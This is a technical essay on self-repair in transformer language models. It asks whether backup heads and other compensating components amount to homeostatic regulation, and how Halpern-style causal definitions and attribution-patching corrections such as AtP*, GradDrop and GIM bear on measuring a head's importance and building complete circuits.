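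This broader view does not admit just any stabilizing effect in a language model, because Cannon tied homeostasis to the conditions an organism needs to stay alive. A language model has no such conditions, so its purpose would have to come from outside, like a refrigerator's.

### Feedback, feedforward and redundancy

A regulator can respond to a disturbance's effect or to its cause. Ashby's example of the first is a water bath with a thermostat, which can't react to a cold flask until the flask cools the water. A mouse that runs for its hole when it notices a cat responds to the cause. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes both in a cow. If its blood cools, a brain center makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But nerves in the skin usually detect cold air before the blood cools, so the temperature in the brain rises without falling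 first.

Feedback responds to the effect of a disturbance, and feedforward responds to its cause. *Historical perspectives on homeostasis* (2019) also describes buffering, which only makes a disturbance less severe, as hair does by slowing heat loss.

A simple calculation shows how feedback and feedforward differ. Suppose an ablation removes *d* logits of support, and *e* is the shortfall that remains after the network responds. A feedforward component reads the lost signal and adds *K* times *d*:

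*e* = *d* − *Kd* = (1 − *K*)*d*

A feedback component reads the remaining shortfall and adds *K* times *e*. Once this settles,

*e* = *d* − *Ke*, so *e* = *d* / (1 + *K*)

| Strength *K* | Shortfall left by feedforward, with *d* = 1 | Shortfall left by feedback, with *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1 (overcorrection) | 0.33 |

With plain redundancy, no component responds. The loss stays at *d*, which is small because other components were already providing most of the support.

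If the network restores 70 percent of a loss, it could be using feedforward control with a strength of 0.7 or feedback control with a strength of about 2.3. A researcher could tell them apart by cancelling part of the repair. A feedback component would then add more repair, but a feedforward component would not, because its input hasn't changed.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small look more like feedforward control than feedback, because they respond to the loss of the name mover heads in particular and not to damage in general. A thermostat uses feedback, so it turns on the heat when the room gets cold, whichever window is open.

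### Compensation in living things

The clearest biological case of regulation in a network is homeostatic synaptic plasticity, in which neurons adjust the strength of their connections to keep their activity near its usual level. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured neurons from rat cortex for two days and found that the neurons' responses to single packets of neurotransmitter grew. When the researchers blocked inhibition instead, the neurons at first fired more, but over two days their responses shrank and firing returned close to its earlier rate. This meets the first five criteria, and few biologists doubt that it also meets the sixth.

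Other compensation involves no regulation. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used the term degeneracy for the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job, as distinct from redundancy, in which the parts are identical. In the genetic code, for example, several three-letter sequences specify the same amino acid, so a mutation that swaps one for another leaves the protein the same, even though nothing has detected the change. Degenerate parts may also do different things in other circumstances. The backup name movers fit this description well, since they differ from one another and copy names in ordinary text.

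Genetic compensation is more surprising. Zebrafish with a disabled *egfl7* gene show no obvious defects, but fish develop severe blood vessel defects when researchers leave the gene intact and block its product. A 2015 study by Andrea Rossi and colleagues found that related genes become more active only in the mutants. Later work traced this kind of response to the breakdown of faulty RNA copied from the mutated gene. Mutants that produce no RNA from the gene don't compensate this way, even though they lack the same protein.

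The fish thus compensate for a missing function without detecting that it is missing, because a by-product of the damage triggers the compensation. Backup heads could work similarly if they respond to a trace left by the name movers rather than to a weak prediction.

| Case | What changes | Trigger | Regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shivering | Muscle activity | Cold skin or blood | Yes |
| Homeostatic synaptic plasticity | Strength of connections | Too much or too little activity | Yes |
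| Genetic compensation in zebrafish | Activity of related genes | Breakdown of faulty RNA | Not of the lost function |
| Degeneracy | Possibly nothing | None needed | No |
| Self-repair | Activations, with weights fixed | A changed residual stream | Disputed |

Of these cases, only homeostatic synaptic plasticity clearly changes the system's parameters, because synaptic strengths are the closest biological counterpart to a model's weights. Genetic compensation changes how active some genes are but not their sequence. Shivering changes only the body's current state, yet it is a standard example of homeostasis. So self-repair could still count as regulation even though the model's weights stay frozen.

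Evolution and training can supply the fixed parameters that a regulator uses. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes Ashby describing how genes can provide a mechanism that adapts to whatever environment it is in.

### Two arguments against regulation that fail

One argument is that self-repair can't be regulation because it is usually partial. But many regulators leave an error. In the feedback formula, *e* never reaches zero, however large *K* is. Ashby gives a more general reason, which is that a regulator guided only by error learns about a disturbance through the very variable it is trying to hold still. The better it does so, the less information it receives. (A controller that keeps increasing its response for as long as an error remains can remove a constant error, but simple proportional control cannot.)

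A second argument starts from the fixed gain that Ahmad and colleagues found in compensating components, which they contrast with "a dynamic, reactive process". However, a thermostat's gain may also be fixed. Bechtel and Bich quote the law that Hammel proposed in 1965 for body temperature:

*R* − *R*₀ = α(*T* − *T*set)

Here *R* is the animal's metabolic rate, *R*₀ its basal rate, *T* the measured temperature, *T*set the set point and α a constant gain. The law of Ahmad and colleagues, *E*(λ) = own + γλ, can take the same form. Subtracting the component's contribution in the intact model, where λ is 1, gives

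*E*(λ) − *E*(1) = γ(λ − 1)

The straight line doesn't determine a set point. The normal dose of 1 now seems to be one, but the equation remains true if any other number replaces both 1s.

Regulation requires the response to affect what the system senses next, and these equations don't include that effect. In an animal, *R* affects *T*, so the two settle together near the set point. In the experiments on language models, the researchers fix λ, and even in an ordinary run a later component can't change the earlier neuron that determines λ. A fixed gain is therefore compatible with regulation but is not evidence for it.

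### Could depth play the part of time?

A transformer may have a feedback loop even though no component reads the final output and no layer runs twice in a forward pass. Suppose an engineer replaced a thermostat that acts ten times with ten identical thermostats that each act once, in sequence. Each would read the temperature left by the one before, and the room would end up just as warm. Similarly, each layer of a transformer reads a residual stream that already contains the corrections of earlier layers.

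If each layer removed a fraction *k* of the remaining shortfall, then after *n* layers the shortfall would be

*e* = (1 − *k*)ⁿ *d*

Four layers that each removed a quarter would together restore about 68 percent of a loss, although no layer had acted twice.

The best evidence that self-repair could involve regulation comes from two cases in which a later component seems to respond to what is left after an earlier correction. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7's suppression of a word leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress. In Pythia-1B, two negative heads barely responded to an ablation until Gupta and colleagues prevented another head from compensating.

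The residual stream can also recover from an added signal. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes an experiment that added a vector to the stream and compared each later layer with an undisturbed run. The difference along the added direction shrank exponentially. The vector would have stayed at full strength unless later layers wrote output in the opposite direction.

The formula predicts exponential decay, but hot coffee also cools roughly exponentially toward room temperature, and nothing regulates it. The resistance that Dam and Gopalakrishnan found in MLP layers could produce the same curve, since it reduces almost any direction by some fraction. Cannon coined "homeostasis" partly to distinguish the body's active responses from simple equilibria like these.

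Several other findings are evidence against a general process of correction through depth. If each layer removed part of a remaining error, layers two or three steps later should also partly oppose a layer's output. But Patrawala and colleagues found consistent opposition only between neighboring layers. They find this puzzling, because it allows only one layer to use the information before the model partly erases it. Opposition from more distant layers could still exist but be hidden if those layers also write in the same direction as the output for other reasons.

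Garg and Beck corrupted part of a number sequence and found that each layer's attention contributed roughly equally to the recovery at the uncorrupted positions. If the layers were correcting an error, their contributions should shrink as the error shrinks. The roughly equal contributions better fit a gradual accumulation of information.

Disturbances don't always fade, either. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) examined typing errors and similar damage to a model's input. In some models, the effect on the activations faded by the middle layers, but in others it grew toward the output. Among the three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama, the growth was stronger in the larger models of each family. But an altered word gives the model different information, so a model that works well doesn't have to return to its original state.

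Overcorrection is also evidence against homeostasis. Under the feedback formula, a settled response never passes its target, but the three smallest Pythia models in the study by Gupta and colleagues did slightly better after ablation than before. A chain of layers could overshoot if each corrected too strongly, so this result doesn't rule out homeostasis. But repair also varies widely from token to token. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as keeping the variety of outcomes as small as possible, and self-repair does not look like good regulation by that standard.

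### A loop through the model's own text

Text generation involves a real loop, because the model reads each token it has produced before choosing the next. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this loop to recover from interference. They asked models practical questions while adding a vector for an unrelated topic to the residual stream at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant answer while the interference continued.

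Explicit recoveries of this kind were rare, occurring in 3.8 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's responses and less than 1 percent of those from four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without interference.

McKenzie and colleagues then gave the model the start of an off-topic answer with no vector added. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent when the vector was present. The trigger therefore seems to be mostly the text, not the altered activations. But reading recent on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement after a correction, so something else also helped the model stay on topic.

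This loop is closer to feedback than anything researchers have found in a single forward pass. The regulated variable is the answer's relevance, the question sets the target, and the model's correction becomes part of its later input. But the loop can't explain self-repair, which occurs even within a single forward pass.

### Judging the four mechanisms

The table applies the six criteria to the four proposed explanations of self-repair. For the fourth, it covers only normalization, because a network's response to unnatural activations has no obvious variable or target.

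| Criterion | Dormant backups | Heads that can do the same job | Suppressing components | Final normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | None identified | Perhaps what is still missing from the prediction | Perhaps confidence in a token | Size of the residual stream |
| Target | None identified | The right answer, which the model has to work out | None identified | A fixed size |
| Sensing | Name movers' output | Perhaps a sign that the job is done | The running prediction, at least in part | Measures the size directly |
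| Both directions | Not tested | Some heads do less when given their own output | Yes, near normal operation | Yes for size, not for the logit |
| Loop | Only through later components | Only through later heads | Only through later components | No |
| Favored for regulating | No evidence | More likely for helping to predict | Plausible for copy suppression | Yes for size, by design |

Homeostasis requires a target, which is the hardest criterion for self-repair to meet. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees because the same temperature is right whatever the weather, but the right logit for "Mary" depends on the text. The target doesn't have to be fixed, since a fever raises the temperature that the body maintains and hibernation lowers it, but something in the body has to set the new level.

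To restore "Mary" to its proper logit after an ablation, a later head would have to determine from the text that "Mary" is the answer and how likely it is. A head that can do that can already do the ablated head's job, so in this case regulating the output is hard to distinguish from having several heads that can do the same thing. The term "degeneracy" describes having several such heads, without assuming that the model detects a fault.

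The case for calling dormant backups regulators is even weaker, because they respond to the name movers rather than to the state of the answer.

Suppressing components come closest to regulation. Head 10.7 responds to the running prediction. It can only subtract, but because it already does so in the intact model, it can subtract either more or less in response. Training may also have favored it for reducing overconfidence.

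But proportional suppression scales support down without holding it at a target. Suppose a component always subtracts 70 percent of the support for a token. Support of 1, 2 or 4 logits then becomes 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2. The differences are smaller in logits, but doubling the support still doubles the result, and removing all the support leaves nothing. Suppression could regulate confidence if it grew faster than the support, but researchers have not shown that it does.

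The final normalization is the simplest mechanism, and it meets the most criteria. It measures the size of the residual stream and rescales it to a fixed value, whether it was too large or too small, in one exact step without a loop. But it regulates the size of the stream rather than the prediction. For the prediction it is at best a buffer, and if an ablation lengthens the stream, normalization adds to the damage.

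### Output or attention?

Total attention to "Mary" is another possible regulated variable, but no one has shown that it stays constant. After researchers remove the name movers, the backups attend more to "Mary", which could help keep the total steady, but the negative heads attend less to it. Each head's own attention weights do have a constant total, but only because the softmax normalizes them.

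The architecture also makes attention hard for later components to detect, because heads add their outputs to the residual stream but not their attention weights. If two attention patterns produce the same output, no later component can distinguish them. Ablating the output of name mover 9.9 also leaves that head's attention unchanged, so the backups in that experiment are responding to a missing output, not to missing attention.

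This matters for theories in which controlling attention requires a model of it. One is the attention schema theory of the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, a coauthor of the study by McKenzie and colleagues. In his theory, the brain controls its attention with the help of a simplified model of attention, and this model is the basis of our belief that we are aware. If self-repair regulated attention, that might suggest that transformers have such a model too, but the evidence doesn't show that self-repair does this. The argument also needs more than Conant and Ashby proved in the theorem that people often cite for the general claim that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. Their theorem applies only to the simplest optimal regulators, and "model" there means only that the regulator's actions are a function of the system's states. A thermostat that turns on below 20 degrees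 can meet that condition without containing anything like a description of the room.

### Tests that could settle it

The most useful missing experiment is to amplify a head's signal instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues tested doses from +1 down to −7, none of them above the normal value. In the closest existing tests on individual heads, Rushing and Nanda fed some heads their own output and found that those heads then contributed less.

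A researcher could multiply the name movers' outputs in GPT-2 small by 1.5 or 2, with the LayerNorm divisors frozen, and record how later heads respond. If the later heads regulate the answer, they should pull it back toward its normal level. The backups could do only a little of this by turning off, since they add little in the intact model. Head 10.7 should subtract more, but a head with a fixed gain would do the same. The test can therefore rule out regulation that works in both directions, but it can't prove feedback.

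A second test would lower the logit difference by the same amount in several ways: weakening the name movers, weakening some other heads, or subtracting the "Mary" direction from the residual stream. A component that regulates the answer should respond similarly each time. McDougall and colleagues have already found that adding the "Mary" direction to the backups' queries doesn't suppress them, although regulation predicts that it should.

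A researcher could look for a loop by ablating a head, letting the first compensating component respond, and then cancelling that response. If later components react to the remaining error, they should make up the difference. Gupta and colleagues found something like this in Pythia-1B, but similar results in other models and on ordinary text would be much stronger evidence. Models that apply the same layer repeatedly, such as the Universal Transformer, would allow a more direct test, because a component can receive the result of its own earlier response as input.

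Researchers could also test for regulation in Conant and Ashby's sense by replacing a head's output on one prompt with its output on hundreds of other texts, first with all later components frozen and then with them free to respond. If the later components are regulating the answer, its logit should vary less when they can respond, even if the average loss is the same. Identifying a target would also require finding a quantity that stays close to the same value across many texts and returns to it after a push in either direction.

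## How important is a head whose loss is compensated?

Compensation makes it hard to say how much a head matters. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, the three name movers in GPT-2 small directly supply 2.52 of the 2.57 logits by which "Mary" leads "John", but ablating them reduces that lead by only 0.28. They account for nearly all of the lead or about a tenth of it, depending on whether we measure their direct contribution or the effect of ablating them. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a perfectly repaired head with a high direct effect is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for".

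### What a head does and what the model loses without it

The direct effect is easy to calculate, and later compensation doesn't change it, but it misses heads that work through other heads. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect, because only a later attention head can carry its output to the final position. The direct effect can also overstate a head's importance if a late MLP layer always cancels part of what the head writes before it reaches the logits.

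The total effect is the right measure for deciding which heads to delete to make a model smaller. It is less suitable for explaining the intact model, because it includes compensation that happens only after the ablation. It may also be least reliable for the most important components, which McGrath and colleagues warn are more likely to be robust to ablation.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who developed fast ways to estimate total effects in their paper *AtP*, don't think a search for important components needs to find those with high direct effects. They point out that researchers can easily calculate direct effects separately, and that these miss components that only help others produce the answer.

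### Suzy, Billy and the backup heads

Philosophers call this problem preemption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but the usual "but for" test implies that it didn't, because the bottle would have broken anyway.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and another takes over if the first is removed. In overdetermination, two causes act at once and either would have been enough. Preemption is easier to investigate, because researchers who have found one cause can remove it and see what takes over. With overdetermination, removing any one cause may change nothing, so researchers have no obvious place to start. Mueller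 knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are not a pure case of preemption, because they already help a little before any ablation.

### Halpern's definition of a cause

McGrath and colleagues suggest using the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's account of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. Under the definition that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes, a fact caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

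1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some set of other variables, the outcome would not have occurred if the fact had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the fact meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock never actually hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw wasn't a cause, because if we remove it, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever other actual facts we hold fixed.

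The same reasoning applies to an idealized name mover and a backup that acts only when the name mover is missing.

| Intervention | Name mover copies "Mary" | Backup copies "Mary" | Model answers "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remove the name mover | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the name mover and freeze the backup | No | No | No |
| Remove the backup | Yes | No | Yes |

According to the third row, the name mover is a cause of the answer, and the backup is not a cause in the intact run. If both heads had been copying "Mary" and either had been enough to produce the answer, neither would be a cause alone, but the two together would be.

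We hold no other component fixed when measuring a head's total effect, and all of them fixed when measuring its direct effect. Halpern's definition also allows holding any subset of them fixed. Gong and colleagues' measurements show how much a head's importance depends on this choice.

| Components held at their intact outputs | Loss from removing the three name movers, in logits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
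| The eight backup heads | 0.85 |
| All other components | 2.52 |

The definition does not settle the dispute, partly because it gives a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree. When the name movers are ablated with the backups frozen, "Mary" still leads by about 1.7 logits. This test therefore makes the name movers a cause of "Mary" leading by at least 2 logits, but not of "Mary" being in the lead. Mueller notes a similar problem in circuit research, where researchers set an arbitrary threshold for how large a component's effect must be for the component to count.

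Cancellation causes another difficulty. Suppose a model needs 1.5 logits of support to answer correctly and gets 2 from most of its components. One more head adds 1 logit, and a later neuron subtracts 1 to cancel it. If we remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting and support stays at 2. But if we freeze the neuron at −1, as Halpern's definition allows, removing the head lowers support to 1 and the model fails. The definition therefore counts the head as a cause of the right answer, even though the neuron always cancels its contribution.

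*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects to the frozen scenario. In the standard model of the story, Billy never misses, so a world where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy still fails to hit the bottle is very far from the actual one. The paper argues that a claim of preemption requires proof. Freezing a backup head raises the same worry, because there may be no real text that produces that combination of activations. For GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues' evidence from the model's weights provides some independent proof of preemption.

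### When important heads remain detectable

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than it might seem. Finding a circuit only requires identifying the important heads, not measuring exactly how important each one is, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. If repair reduces one head's measured effect from 1 logit to 0.3 and a typical head's effect is 0.01, the important head still stands out.

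This argument works less well when repair is uneven. In GPT-2 small, the average name mover's direct contribution is twelve times the average backup's. But when Gong and colleagues ablated these heads one at a time, the average loss was about 0.10 logits for a name mover and 0.05 for a backup, a ratio of only two to one. With losses this close, a small change in the cutoff could put a head on the wrong side of it.

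The argument fails when repair is complete or excessive. Rushing and Nanda accept that this can happen on narrow tasks or with some tools. The three smallest Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested did slightly better without heads that had supported the right answer. Ablation alone would make these heads seem useless or even harmful.

### Changing the intervention

Researchers can remove some kinds of compensation by changing how they intervene.

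| Method | Reason for using it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Resample instead of zero ablation | Zeros can change the size of the residual stream more and are less like real outputs | Backups can still respond, and the strength of the intervention varies |
| Freeze LayerNorm | Surviving contributions can't grow just because the stream shrank | Other components can still respond |
| Patch a single path | It isolates one route by which a head affects the output | It misses effects that need several routes at once |
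| Ablate several heads together | The heads can't cover for one another | The number of possible sets is enormous |

Path patching is close to Halpern's approach. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) suggests treating Suzy's throw as a cause along a path, with Billy's hit held at its actual value.

Joint ablation addresses redundancy most directly, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three to test. Conditional co-ablation avoids most of these tests by starting from heads that researchers already know.

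*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) shows that single ablations can mislead badly. Ye trained small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, to reverse or sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists. Ye compared the damage from ablating each component with the component's gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in its weights. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18.

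Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they rank much higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Each model had about three or four such heads, so adding their separate losses would predict a drop of roughly 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times that. Ye's figure of 14 times the predicted damage instead divides the joint loss by the average loss from a single component. The result is strong evidence of redundancy but weaker evidence of self-repair, because Ye did not measure how later components changed.

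### Correcting gradient scores

Ablating every component separately is too expensive in a large model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the output's gradient:

estimated effect = (replacement output − normal output) · gradient

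Compensation can make these estimates much too small. In a hypothetical example, a head directly raises the answer's logit by 1, and a later layer responds by lowering it by 0.9, so the true total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10 percent, the estimate becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop, the correction that Kramár and colleagues propose, repeats the calculation with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero. It then combines the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the layer that subtracts gives an estimate of 1, so the head no longer looks negligible. In a 12-layer model, the combined estimate would be (1 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.1. (The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of these numbers.)

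Kramár and colleagues combined GradDrop with a better estimate of changes in attention and called the result AtP*. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three neurons that attribution patching had badly underrated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, a sign of strong cancellation. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer. It also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ between prompts.

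AtP* still estimates the total effect, so even a perfect estimate would be zero for a fully repaired head. Gong and colleagues found that it identified backups poorly in the intact model, with an AUC of 0.665. When they compared AtP* scores before and after removing the name movers, the AUC rose to 0.938, almost the same as for conditional co-ablation. Measuring heads both with and without the name movers therefore matters much more than the choice between these two scores.

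In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) correct for compensation within a single attention head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information. If a researcher removes one position's attention score, the softmax moves that position's weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. Only removing both scores changes the output. The gradient for each score is therefore close to zero, even though the two positions together determine the result.

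GIM calculates gradients as if the head spread its attention more evenly, which makes the estimate closer to the effect of removing several attention scores together. It also freezes normalization and corrects for double counting where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. On a benchmark's measure of how well the selected circuits preserve a model's performance, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. On the benchmark's other measure, it did about as well as the best earlier method.

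The attention correction may not account for most of this gain. In a related test, which ranked input words by their importance to the model's answer, Edin and colleagues removed each correction in turn. For Llama-3.2-1B on yes-or-no questions, the score was 0.69 with all three corrections. It fell to 0.68 without the attention correction, 0.45 without the correction for double counting and 0.36 without frozen normalization. Edin and colleagues also caution that the joint effect is the right quantity only if the change under study would affect several attention scores at once.

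### Searching for either-or connections

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for redundancy in the connections between components. They describe three ways a component can depend on its inputs. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

Most circuit searches use noising, which starts with a normal run and replaces parts of it. Noising misses OR gates, because removing one input has no effect while another remains. Denoising starts with a run on an altered prompt and restores parts of the normal run. It finds both inputs of an OR gate, because restoring either one brings back the answer. But it misses AND gates, because restoring one input isn't enough.

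The two approaches can give very different results for the same head, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for name mover 9.9. Mueller recommends using both.

Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in three existing search methods and tested them on GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits with the same number of connections found by noising alone. The results also varied less between repeated searches. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the average number of differences fell by about 5, 22 and 90 in the three methods. However, the circuits were no better at reproducing the intact model's behavior, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

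In the IOI circuit, the inputs to OR gates almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of name movers and their backups. But an OR gate is symmetric in its inputs, whereas name movers suppress some of the backups, so finding an OR gate doesn't show whether the redundancy is preemption or overdetermination.

### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behavior by itself. Completeness, which Wang and colleagues also required, concerns what happens after ablation. For a circuit *C*, a model *M* and any set *K* of the circuit's components, the gap is

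incompleteness(*K*) = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

where *F* is the average logit difference. A complete circuit has a small gap for every choice of *K*.

If a circuit includes the name movers but no backups and matches GPT-2 small's logit difference of 2.57, it is faithful to the intact model. A natural test is to remove the name movers from both the circuit and the model. The model then still has a logit difference of 2.29, but the circuit has almost nothing left to copy the name. When Gong and colleagues added the heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest to an incomplete IOI circuit, its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

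Checking every set *K* is impractical, since the 26 heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues have about 67 million subsets. Chen and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the model fails. This test detects missing backups, but a circuit can pass it without being able to do the task. Removing one input breaks an AND gate, so the smallest circuit that passes needs only one input from each AND gate, while a faithful circuit needs every input.

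A complete circuit may include backup heads that Halpern's definition would not count as causes of the answer in the intact run. An explanation of why the model answered "Mary" on one occasion can leave out a backup head that did nothing, but anyone trying to disable the behavior needs to know about that head.
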